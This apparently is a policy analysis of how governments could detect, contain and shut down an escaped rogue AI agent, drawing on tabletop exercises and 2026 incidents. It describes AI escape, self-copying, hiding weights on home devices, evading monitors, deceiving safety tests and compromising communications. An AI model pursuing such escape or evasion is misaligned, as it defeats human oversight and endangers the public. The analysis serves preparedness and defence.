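| How did staff monitor it? | Records of its actions and written reasoning, including any gaps | Investigators could work out when the escape began |
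| How can others detect and stop it? | Typical network traffic, known weaknesses, and a copy for testing countermeasures | Network owners would have something specific to look for |

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that incident reports identify the exact model and system version, along with runtime details such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. It also recommends that developers keep documents on the model's design, training, test results and safeguards, and share them with investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might get to use the same version under the same conditions.

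These proposals work best when the agent has stayed where its operator put it. Once it has moved to rented servers, the developer can no longer see its instructions or actions. The developer's records stop around the moment of escape and become less useful as the escaped copies change, so officials would want them quickly.

The developer's copy could also save investigators some work. RAND's players wanted to capture the model and study it, but if they had known who trained it, they could have asked the developer for its copy. A captured copy would still be useful, because it might contain new instructions, notes the agent had kept or changes to its weights.

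In RAND's published scenario, however, nobody identifies the agents' developer. Officials would have to call every company with a capable enough model and ask whether the agents were theirs. If officials had captured the agents' weights, a company could quickly compare them with its own. If they had only a record of the agents' behaviour, the company would have to judge whether the agents were its own, and it would have little reason to hurry if the answer might be embarrassing.

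### An in-house team or a partnership

RAND's players did not settle whether the government should analyse unfamiliar models itself or rely on a rapid partnership with AI companies. Many saw the concentration of AI talent in the private sector as a reason to partner with the companies, which might also have more advanced capabilities than the government.

Britain has gone furthest towards an internal team. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a group at the AI Security Institute that attacks models to find their weaknesses. The group took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. It shares its results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the institute showed in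 April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and that other countries then asked to learn from the institute's work.

A government can therefore build expertise before a crisis. But the institute tests models with their developers' consent. Studying a hostile copy taken from a third party's server would be harder, and the institute might never have seen a model that escaped during development.

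The American equivalent is in a weaker position. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its staff had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) linked to concerns about the centre's independence. In an escape, that connection might get a warning to the President's advisers faster, but it could also make the centre's findings less credible if the White House had a political reason to play the incident down.

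A partnership with the developer would also have to include the owners of the affected networks, because they hold much of the evidence. If a water company recorded strange commands to its pumps, the developer's engineers might recognise the pattern, but only if somebody sent them the records. Players also expected to need the companies that make and operate robots and other machines. Many of those machines may be imported, so some manufacturers would be abroad.

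Players also wanted developers to keep building AI during the crisis. In every run, at least some argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted a playbook for developing and deploying these quickly. The same groups wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised. To do both, a committee would have to rely on the developers to tell it which data centres were not compromised, and it would have trouble checking the answer.

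Nobody played the developer in Robot Insurgency, nor apparently in the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation. Participants in both games wanted the developer to cooperate, but with nobody in that role, neither game tested how a company's managers and lawyers would respond. Adding a player with instructions to protect the company would make either game much more realistic.

CISA's 2024 exercises did include real companies. The second tested a draft playbook for collaborating on AI security incidents, with AI companies and infrastructure businesses that were adopting AI. Reflecting on the exercise in *Thoughts*, Joseph Lucas argued that "information sharing" describes the problem too broadly. Companies may already have channels for doing so and stay silent because the risks seem greater than the benefits. If so, another hotline would achieve little unless the government also addressed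 what companies fear, such as lawsuits, prosecution or competitors learning how their systems work.

### The European officials and their national champion

The officials who played cabinet members in Germany, the Netherlands and France did have a developer to deal with. In their scenario, the state had publicly backed and funded the company behind FlowGPT, the model that criminals were exploiting. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the company meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of moving against a strategic asset.

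The officials had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves, so they depended on the developer's account of the risks and could not be confident about how serious the danger was. The problem is worse when the developer is a national champion, because the company would want to play down the danger and ministers who had promoted it would have reasons to believe the company. If an independent laboratory had reported the same low risk, the cabinet could at least have known that the laboratory had no subsidy to protect.

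This uncertainty affected practical choices. The officials' proposals for protecting vulnerable systems included restricting access to the model and simulating attacks on critical systems. Restricting access hurts legitimate users, so a cabinet would want to know how much the model was adding to what criminals could already do. The officials also found specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad warnings or silence. A hospital can act on a warning about a particular flaw, and the developer may be the only one who knows that its model has been exploiting that flaw.

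RAND wrote the champion into the script, so the exercises show how senior officials reasoned in this position but not how often a government would be in it. A US government that had staked much of its economic policy on AI investment might also hesitate to act against a leading developer, even one it had never funded.

The officials would have gained less from the company's cooperation if the model had escaped. FlowGPT's developer could presumably have watched the criminals' accounts and blocked them. The developer of an escaped model could still explain the model to officials, but it couldn't switch off copies running on other people's servers.

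### Funding and contracts as leverage

The European officials saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to get more information from developers. They also wanted structured flows of information between developers and government, so that in a crisis ministers would not depend on what a company chose to share.

This leverage is most useful before anything goes wrong. A grant or contract could require the developer to keep certain logs, have an engineer on call at night and let government experts test new models. During a crisis, threatening to cancel the contract would be much less effective. The company's lawyers might consider disclosure riskier than losing one customer, and the government might itself be using the product.

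Companies seem to care about government business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August 2026, while the White House worked with AI companies on undisclosed safety measures, technology companies were pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. Lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Outsiders, including the water companies and hospitals that might need information in an emergency, cannot tell whether the measures include duties to share it.

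A government has much less leverage over a developer in another country. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) recommends that the European Union reduce its strategic dependence on American frontier models, monitor autonomous agents in real time and invest in AI defences. If an escaped American model were running in Dutch hospitals, the Dutch cabinet might have to wait for the US government to pass on information from the developer. Better domestic monitoring would give the Dutch their own evidence. Replacing American models would take years and would not stop an American one from escaping.

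### Relying on the company that caused the crisis

A developer whose model has killed people has strong reasons to describe the escape as small, recent and somebody else's fault. The committee most needs to know whether the attack was an accident, and the answer may also determine who pays for the damage.

The usual argument for relying on the developer is that nobody else understands the system. The American government had to decide whether to rely on BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010. When critics urged it to push BP aside, Thad Allen, the Coast Guard admiral leading the response, asked what it would replace the company with. BP had the engineers and equipment to work on a well a mile under the sea. But it also faced fines that depended on how much oil escaped, and in 2012 it pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress by giving misleading information about the flow. Government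 scientists eventually estimated the flow at more than ten times the early official figure.

BP's engineers kept working on the well while other people measured the leak. Officials could divide the work similarly after an AI escape. Only the developer has the logs, the original weights and the list of passwords the agent held. But outsiders given the same material can check the developer's judgements about how dangerous the model is and whether it is contained. Even the developer's engineers, who know how they trained the model, often cannot explain why it behaves as it does.

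Somani and colleagues found that independent evaluators do little to validate developers' own tests and monitoring. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they choose. That is overstated, given the British institute's work, but an assessor who needs the company's next contract also has a conflict of interest.

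Even an honest developer could mislead the government. In one run of the AI Futures Project's game, the AI wanted power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests mainly looked for blatant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided, so they missed the problem. If the President had called, the companies could have sincerely replied that their model had passed. A person played the AI, so the run illustrates this weakness but does not measure it.

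The same run included a power struggle inside an American AI company. Physical control of the computers became important, as did control of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's request. One of the AI's goals was to follow its developer's published rules, which gave weight to the system prompt, so a faction that controlled the prompt could steer the model. The person playing the AI also had copies with different prompts come into conflict.

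In such a struggle, a chief executive speaking to an official might no longer be able to get into the machine room. Before relying on the company's promises, the government would need to know who could reach the computers, who could change the model's instructions and whether anyone had recently changed them. If a faction had told the model to resist the faction's rivals, officials could negotiate with its members or arrest them.

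### The companies' own rehearsals

AI companies are rehearsing too, but largely for a different problem. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for a public and political backlash after a catastrophe. They expected the catastrophe to cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

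According to Curi, the planning includes testing worst-case scenarios but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives know that regulation has no chance of passing now, and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to afterwards. They assume that Democrats would move fast to shut down AI but would struggle, partly because the economy depends on AI investment and many open-weight models are already in circulation. OpenAI told Curi that it runs "preparedness exercises" on a range of scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

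Companies may legitimately prepare for hostile politicians, and some may also drill their engineers in containing an escape, as Somani and colleagues recommend. But the rehearsals Curi describes would still leave companies better prepared than government officials. A company could come to the first meeting with its explanation and proposed legislation ready while officials were still trying to find out which model had escaped.

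### Arrangements to make beforehand

Governments could reduce their dependence on the developer's account by testing models themselves. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports an October 2026 letter in which Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to set safety standards and test frontier models more rigorously, including for their ability to evade a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run risky tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators to make them less dependent on the companies they assess. Evaluators would be most useful in an emergency if they had already used the model's predecessors and had a contract that let them start work the same day.

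When the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates an air crash, it brings in the aircraft maker's engineers for their knowledge, but it excludes lawyers and insurers and decides the probable cause on its own. An AI investigation could copy this arrangement. That would be harder while the agents were still spreading, because the engineers helping the investigation would also be trying to stop the agents.

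Routine contact between officials and developers before an emergency would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) compares AI incident reports to the reports doctors and manufacturers make about medical complications and faulty equipment, and argues that incident reporting narrows the gap between what industry and government know. Officials who had handled a dozen minor reports from a developer would know its engineers and have some idea of what was normal there. Some of this contact would come from legal duties to report, but companies could also report near misses voluntarily.

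Wasil and colleagues wanted emergency plans to include a company contact. This should be an engineer on duty who has permission to share logs before the legal department has met. Staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were due to meet the President's advisers on 4 August 2026 about voluntary safety testing, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). The White House therefore knows people at these companies, but those who attend policy meetings may not be able to find a missing copy of a model. Somani and colleagues also want protected channels for employee disclosures, which would matter if managers were playing down an escape.

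The line to the developer has to be secure. The RAND players who suspected that the agents had compromised the telecommunications network asked for secure, trusted communications. Even before agents compromise a network, one with wide access to the developer's systems might be able to read the staff's email and chat, including their plans for stopping it. Engineers and officials could prepare separate phones, numbers on paper and an agreed way to confirm who is calling, since AI can imitate a voice. The government's priority service for emergency calls gets callers through congested networks but would not protect them on compromised ones. If everything else failed, officials could send someone to the developer's headquarters, which for several leading American developers is in or near San Francisco.

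## Shutting down, isolating or seizing systems at home

An official who reached the developer's headquarters would probably start by asking the engineers to stop the model. The engineers could stop only the copies they run themselves, so players in every run of Robot Insurgency also wanted to shut down machines the agents might have infected and isolate critical infrastructure to protect it from attack. Smith and colleagues report that players in every run questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide-scale shutdown.

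Officials who talk about "shutting it down" might mean any of four actions, which require different people and cause different kinds of damage. The table's entries are mostly inferences, because none of the exercises measured how long a shutdown would take or what it would cost.

| Action | Who must act | How fast | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model at its developer | The developer's engineers | Minutes to hours | Customers lose the service and research stalls | Copies on anyone else's computers |
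| Isolate a data centre | Its owner, or the FBI with a warrant | Hours, once someone knows which one | Every other customer in the building loses service | Copies that have already moved on |
| Take control of compute | The government, with the staff of cloud companies | Probably days or weeks, since no scheme exists | Disruption for everyone who rents chips | Hijacked office and home computers, and chips abroad |
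| Switch off machines the AI might hijack | Manufacturers, operators and owners | Minutes by a remote switch that still works, days or weeks by hand | Transport, water, power or factory output | The AI itself |

### Stopping the model at its developer

In 2026 two developers showed how quickly they could stop a model. Anthropic withdrew two models on the day the Commerce Department's letter arrived (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). This was easy because the models were on the company's own servers and were not resisting.

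OpenAI's engineers had to stop agents that had broken through the company's defences. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, after a security alert about unusual activity. It later quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the break-in. It also paused training of its newest models. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

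OpenAI has since changed its rules so that staff must pause an activity when the company's monitoring software raises a severe alert, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune reports that the alert may take up to 30 minutes to arrive, so an agent could have about an hour before it is paused. OpenAI wants severe cases eventually to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

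A pause rule helps only if the monitor detects something. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a test of Anthropic's monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each tried ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and never caught half of them. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but the company had already used its investigation of the break-in to improve its monitors. The improved monitors may do worse against a different kind of escape. They also read the model's written reasoning, which does not always reflect what the model is doing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new form of monitoring requires roughly 20 per cent more compute.

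A developer can also take steps short of a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the government consider requiring graduated controls, such as slowing the model down, giving it less compute, disabling one capability, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill would also require a developer that receives a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and activity records. Otherwise, frightened staff might delete everything, including the copy that investigators need to study.

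### Isolating a data centre

Players proposed isolating data centres in both turns, first as a no-regret action and then as the mildest way of attacking the agents.

Isolation can mean cutting a building's network connections or cutting its power. If staff disconnect the network but leave the machines running, the agents lose contact with the outside and investigators can still see what they were doing. Cutting the power stops the agents but erases anything held only in working memory. Large data centres also have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running through a power cut, so having the electricity company cut the supply would not be enough. In either case, the government would want help from people who work in the building.

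One data centre may serve thousands of organisations, and its operator may not know what most of them do there. If a hospital runs its appointment system in the same building as the agents, isolating the building also cuts off that system. The operator could limit the harm by disconnecting only the agents' servers, but it would have to trust its records of which servers those were.

Gruetzemacher expects isolation to work either very early or hardly at all. An AI confined to one building is a local problem, but an AI that has reached a second building has probably spread to many more, so officials are unlikely to face a case in which closing just two or three data centres would be enough. Closing data centres also works only if the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. An AI that expected the closures might have spread to home computers and other devices that no cloud company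 controls.

Officials would find little published analysis of how to do this well. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures with worldwide reach. He deliberately left out local ones, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres, although he thinks they are probably critical to an overall strategy. Players in all four runs wanted local measures, which experts have studied less than nuclear explosions in space.

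### Taking control of compute

Seizing compute goes further than isolating a data centre, because the government, rather than the owner, would decide which programs could run on the chips and for whom. Smith and colleagues do not report any group proposing this. The closest their players came was isolating data centres that the agents might have compromised. Physical control of the computers mattered in the AI Futures Project's game, but the struggle was between factions inside a company.

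A government might still want to seize compute, for instance to deny chips to the agents or to reserve them for the people fighting the agents. It would then need engineers to run the data centres, and most of them already work for the companies that own the centres. Ordering those companies to disconnect certain customers and prioritise others would achieve much of the same result with less disruption.

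To prepare, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments, developers and others share more information, including about where compute is located. Gruetzemacher proposes that officials design emergency controls on compute allocation before they need them.

The Center for a New American Security made a more ambitious proposal in 2024, which Axios describes as the "ultimate kill switch". Advanced AI chips would run only with a valid licence. Officials could stop a chip by withholding its licence, without having to find the building it was in, which would greatly help against agents that hide. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated tampering, and every country with access to such chips would have to agree to use them. The licensing office would also be an obvious target, since an agent that broke into it could license its own chips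 and stop everyone else's.

### Switching off the machines

In turn 1, players worried most about the cyber-physical systems that had just killed people. They did not know which were most vulnerable, so they asked how to shut down the riskiest ones and leave the rest running. Smith and colleagues infer that the government would first have to know which systems are in use across the country.

The U.S. government knows more about some types of machine than others. A few companies operate most driverless taxis and can contact their own vehicles. The Federal Aviation Administration registers drones, so officials could find many of the owners but could not land the drones. Factory robots have no comparable national register.

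Players also discussed what an off switch should look like. A remote switch could stop a fleet in minutes, but it runs on software that the agents might have taken over. Some players therefore wanted physical switches built into the machines. Agents could not easily override these, but a person would have to reach the machine, which may be dangerous if it is a moving car. Remote switches would also let an attacker who gained control of them stop everything at once.

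Gruetzemacher suggests building robots whose hardware lets them work only while they keep receiving a cryptographic permit from a system under human control. A robot would stop when its permit ran out, without anyone having to reach it. But a fault in the permit system would stop every robot that depended on it, so hospitals and water plants would need another way to operate.

Software companies sell narrower switches. Axios describes MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch" as blocking the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator at a customer of MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account. This would help a business whose own agent misbehaves, but it would not stop agents that had broken in with stolen passwords or were running on rented servers.

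Stopping a machine does not always make it safe. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped and blocked the road at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. A water pump that stops can cause as much trouble as one that runs on the wrong commands. Players therefore wanted manual backups as well as switches. When hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and turned the power back on by hand within hours. Utilities can do this only if they keep the manual controls and the staff who know how to use them.

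The players asked which infrastructure to unplug first, and the answer depends partly on which systems can be operated manually. They started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of 16 critical sectors, which covers too much of the economy to set an order. A list of how long each system can run disconnected would be more useful. A water plant that can operate by hand for a week should come off the network early, even if the evidence of danger is weak. A payment network is of little use once disconnected, so officials would need much better evidence before unplugging it.

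### Automatic cut-offs and graduated measures

Other industries already use the automatic cut-offs, known as circuit breakers, that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day, and nuclear reactors shut down automatically when their readings become unsafe. A company using AI agents could have automatic kill switches, limits on how fast an agent can make decisions, and points at which the agent must wait for a person.

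Against an adversary, officials would instead escalate through Gruetzemacher's classes of measures, from isolating one facility to cutting power, and would keep each measure in place until they had confirmed that the threat was gone.

Circuit breakers suit turn 1 of RAND's exercise, even though nobody yet knows whether the attack was an accident. If the cars in Los Angeles had pulled over and the water plants had switched to manual control as soon as their commands fell outside normal limits, some of the 26 people killed might have lived, whether the commands came from China, terrorists or an AI. Breakers have to be in place before the crisis, so a committee that first discusses them in turn 1 is too late.

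Turn 2 looks more like an adversarial case, although the agents' silence leaves some doubt. Gruetzemacher classifies adversaries by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. RAND's agents have spread worldwide, but players cannot tell how capable they are. They might be a swarm of fairly simple programs, hard to remove because they are everywhere, or a sophisticated system that has already planned for a shutdown. Officials could clear a swarm one network at a time, but a sophisticated system might watch them clear the first network and change its methods before they reached the second.

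In turn 2, officials would have to stop the breakers from resetting automatically, because a reset would reconnect the agents. They would also have to consider that the agents might trip breakers on purpose to cause disruption. Gruetzemacher wants a breaker that has been tampered with to disconnect by default, which makes sense for a network link but is dangerous for a ventilator. Automatic breakers are generally a poor choice for the power grid because a false alarm would do so much harm.

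As an exception, Gruetzemacher suggests that the people who run critical infrastructure might need standing orders to shut down by default if the government could not reach them. The government could well lose contact if the agents had compromised the telephone networks. But with such orders in place, an agent could black out a region just by blocking calls to the people who run its infrastructure.

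### When to act, and how widely

The argument for acting early is that containment becomes harder with time. Gruetzemacher describes a short period just after a capable system escapes when it has not yet set up spare copies and still depends on a few identifiable computers. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The players in Robot Insurgency also leaned toward acting early because they feared another attack.

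Acting on weak evidence can also cause serious disruption. In May 2021 criminals encrypted files on the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company did not know how far the criminals had got, so it shut the pipeline down for five days. Drivers rushed to buy petrol and many filling stations ran dry. Investigators found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls. The shutdown was reasonable given what managers knew that morning, but a government would need to be much surer before shutting down several industries at once.

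Officials could demand more evidence for steps that are harder to undo. OpenAI's rule of pausing training unless staff can rule out danger works because restarting is fairly easy. A similar rule could apply to disconnecting a water plant that has manual controls. If officials applied it to a region's electricity, one faulty monitor could cause a disaster.

The choice between a broad and a targeted shutdown depends heavily on what officials can identify. Players preferred targeted shutdowns to avoid catastrophic effects on the public. But the government's June order, aimed only at foreign users, cut off all of Anthropic's customers because the company could not easily sort them by nationality. In an emergency, officials might likewise choose a broad shutdown because they could not organise a narrower one in time.

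A broad shutdown might also disable the AI-enabled defences that players wanted, since these need working data centres. Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI for defence. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly and compete with the rogue AI for computing resources, while a "hunter/killer" AI would seek it out and destroy it. He regards both as speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher adds that a hunter/killer AI would probably need as much freedom as the AI it was hunting, and thinks such tools would be more useful for removing a contained AI than for stopping one that is still spreading.

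The government could settle some of this beforehand by choosing a few data centres for defensive AI, checking them thoroughly and keeping them apart from commercial networks. It should probably avoid using the model that escaped. If a flaw in training made that model behave badly, a copy used for defence might have the same flaw.

### The cost of a shutdown, and backups

Players knew that their emergency measures would harm the economy and society and asked how much, but the after-action report contains no estimates. Smith and colleagues infer that analysts need to study both how well such measures work and what other effects they have.

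A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike gives some idea of the scale. On 19 July 2024 it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1 per cent of the total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some businesses took days to recover. The crash was an accident, and no one was trying to make the repairs harder.

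Gruetzemacher expects that losing digital networks for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains now depend on them. Losing power is more dangerous, since it threatens medical equipment as well as food and water. The paper recommends preparing food supplies first, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Medicine and electricity supplies also need attention. It is not publicly known whether the government's existing plans would be adequate for a nationwide shutdown.

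Preparation could also affect the decision to order a shutdown. A President who believes a shutdown will leave cities without food may wait too long to order one, and having tested food plans can make it possible to act sooner. Gruetzemacher also argues that credible plans might deter an AI from trying to take over. That is more speculative, because it assumes the AI knows about the plans and weighs its chances.

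In turn 2 of every run, players thought the agents had probably compromised critical infrastructure so badly that engineers could not easily repair it. They wanted backups from which to restore essential systems, including finance, food and health care. The shipping company Maersk needed such a backup in 2017, when the NotPetya malware wiped its computers around the world and destroyed nearly all copies of the data that controlled access to its network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken the office there offline before the malware arrived, and Maersk used it to rebuild the network.

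The safest backup is offline, because one that is always connected could be infected or erased along with the original. It should also predate the escape, but the date of the escape may be unknown. If a bank restored yesterday's copy of its records, it might bring back an agent that had been in the system undetected for weeks, while restoring last month's copy would mean working out a month of payments again.

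The agents might also return from copies hidden elsewhere. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides pieces of its weights on many home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when the government is reported to be lifting restrictions. To guard against this, operators could restart systems in a limited "safe mode" and check them before restoring full service. Replacing the network and computing equipment would be safer, but Gruetzemacher thinks a government would be unlikely to do so unless the damage were close to threatening humanity's survival.

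### What to tell the public

The two groups that discussed the public never agreed on whether civilians should destroy suspect machines. The answer depends on the machine. Someone facing a robot that is attacking people should stop it if they can. But smashing a parked delivery robot would not harm the AI, whose weights are on a server somewhere. It would destroy a machine that engineers might have made safe with a software update, and possibly evidence too. The government could tell people to switch off their own devices where that is safe, keep away from machines they do not own, and report any that behave dangerously. Medical devices would need a separate instruction, because a frightened patient might unplug one.

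The public would also need to hear about the government's own shutdowns. During the Colonial Pipeline closure, drivers who feared a shortage bought extra petrol and made the shortage worse, and a federal safety agency warned people not to put petrol in plastic bags. After a wider shutdown, people would want to know which services were off, for how long, and where to get water, cash and medicine. Companies would have to provide some of these answers, so the messages and the shutdown plans need to be written together.

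In turn 1, officials could not truthfully say who was responsible, and a confident guess might make people less willing to believe the announcement in turn 2. They could still give useful advice, such as switching off a car's remote connection, which makes sense whoever is attacking it. By turn 2, people might also receive false instructions in a convincing imitation of an official's voice. The Federal Emergency Management Agency supports a network of radio stations with backup power that can reach most of the population. Before any crisis, the government could tell people to check emergency instructions against those stations' broadcasts.

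## Containing copies of the model in other countries

An American order does not bind a company hosting a copy of the model on a rented server in Frankfurt or Shenzhen. American officials could ask the host government to act, or they could break into the server themselves or attack the building that houses it. Gruetzemacher writes that dealing with an AI that has entrenched itself worldwide will take either coordination or violations of other countries' sovereignty, but leaves the geopolitics out of the framework.

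Police already cooperate across borders against criminals' servers. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep contact points open around the clock, so an American investigator can quickly ask a German one to preserve a server's data. China and Russia have not joined. In January 2021 police from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals rented out, and later used the network to remove the malware from victims' machines. The operation succeeded, but investigators had spent nearly two years mapping the network beforehand.

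### How a delay multiplies copies

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose 100 copies are running on the day of the escape and the number doubles every day. After a week there are 100 × 2⁷ = 12,800. Now suppose that each day, after the copies have doubled, cooperating governments delete every copy in their territory. If a share *s* of the copies is in those governments' territory, the number is multiplied by 2 × (1 − *s*) each day.

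| Who deletes copies | Share within reach | Daily factor | Copies after a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 12,800 |
| One government | 40% | 1.2 | About 360 |
| That government and a partner | 70% | 0.6 | About 3 |

One government acting alone helps a lot in this example, but the copies keep multiplying. Their number falls only if the cooperating governments can reach more than half of them. The assumptions are generous, since no government would find every copy on its territory every day, and an AI that noticed the deletions would put its new copies elsewhere. Even the three copies left in the last row could multiply again. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, has argued that people cannot stop an escaped rogue AI from taking over unless they can track down or contain all the copies.

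Scarce compute would slow the growth. If each copy needed a server with eight AI chips, 12,800 copies would occupy about 100,000 chips. Another week of doubling would take 13 million chips, and the AI would run out of servers it could rent or hijack long before that. Vermeer also expects that a rogue AI would have to gather computing power from scattered devices while fighting their defences. It might get by with smaller, weaker versions of itself, or decide that a few hundred copies were enough.

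Detection would also slow the AI's spread, because customers of a hijacked data centre would notice their own work slowing down. The AI could copy itself more slowly to avoid being spotted, but that would give governments more time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments keep track of where AI chips are, which would help them further. The United States hosts most of the world's AI supercomputers and China comes second, so these two countries could probably reach most of the places where a large model can run well. This seems to be the best practical reason for an American committee to want Beijing's help.

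### What happened when players went international

In the Washington game based on *AI 2027* that Krueger described, players shut the AI down worldwide and still conceded. The AI had conspicuously gone rogue, but the players needed a few months to lock everything down, and by then a copy was hidden on a few computers. They had also switched off every AI that might have been able to compete with it.

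The delay is the most believable part of the story. It is much less clear what an AI could do from a few computers once the large data centres were offline.

A player in two runs of the AI Futures Project's game said the runs ended very differently. In one, the American government was more worried about AI and more competent than the player expects it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and the AI won easily.

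The player attributes the difference to leverage. China would accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future, because otherwise it faced losing the race. The United States was ahead and did not care about the risk, and China had nothing comparable to offer it. Even economic partners such as Brazil would not back the Chinese proposal, because they feared opposing Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time, although another person involved thought China could have played more aggressively.

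In the China-led game, conventional missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's compute. This made Taiwan, which produces most advanced chips, even more important, because each month of its production was now larger relative to the remaining supply. Bombing data centres to stop an AI might therefore make a war over Taiwan more likely, a danger RAND's players already had in mind when they suspected China.

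Two runs with different assumptions cannot establish that American leadership decides the outcome. The humans' victory came from pausing development, so it is better evidence about prevention than about recovering a model that has already spread. In these accounts, nobody found and removed copies of a capable AI running worldwide.

### A back channel to Beijing

In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, players wanted a back channel to Beijing set up beforehand, so that officials on both sides would already be familiar with the threat and could coordinate a response. According to Smith and colleagues, players also wanted plans for cooperating quickly with other countries, because diplomats could hardly arrange cooperation within the scenario's one week.

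In March 2026, cooperation between the United States and China looked unlikely. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that competition between the two countries had stalled talks on global AI governance. The United States had no incentive to bind its own industry by treaty, and China could not accept inspections that gave outsiders access to model weights. Wilkinson and colleagues expected real progress only after a crisis, and advised preparing for one with back channels like the Cold War's "red phones" and draft treaties that governments could adopt at short notice.

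Washington and Beijing moved sooner than that. The two governments were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, and China's State Council confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said talks in Shenzhen would cover sharing test methods and creating a direct alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

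RAND's players would have welcomed a U.S.-China channel for AI alerts, but they wanted more than alerts. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Bessent described either side warning the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but in turn 1 of Robot Insurgency neither government knows whose model is involved, so each could wait for the other to call.

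Trust is the other difficulty. If American officials asked China to disconnect several large data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might suspect a trick. They would be more likely to act on evidence they could check themselves, such as a pattern of network traffic to look for on their own servers. The two governments could agree now on what such evidence should include.

Contact with another government also depends on someone there answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US Secretary of Defense. A channel between technical staff who exchange routine messages every month might be more likely to stay open during a political quarrel than one between ministers. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend expert networks alongside diplomatic ones, and find from past crises that governments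 respond best through institutions that already exist.

### Lines the AI has not compromised

In turn 2, players in all four runs recommended responses that depended on large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. Only one group distrusted the telecommunications network, and if it was right, the other three could not have carried out their plans.

An AI that could read the diplomats' messages could move its copies out of a country before that country acted. One that could forge messages might do more harm, for instance by sending Beijing a false American threat. Dedicated lines would help, as long as the equipment at each end had never been connected to ordinary networks. Embassies could also deliver messages by hand, since a few hours' delay would matter less than a forged order to shut down.

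### Allies, adversaries and open weights

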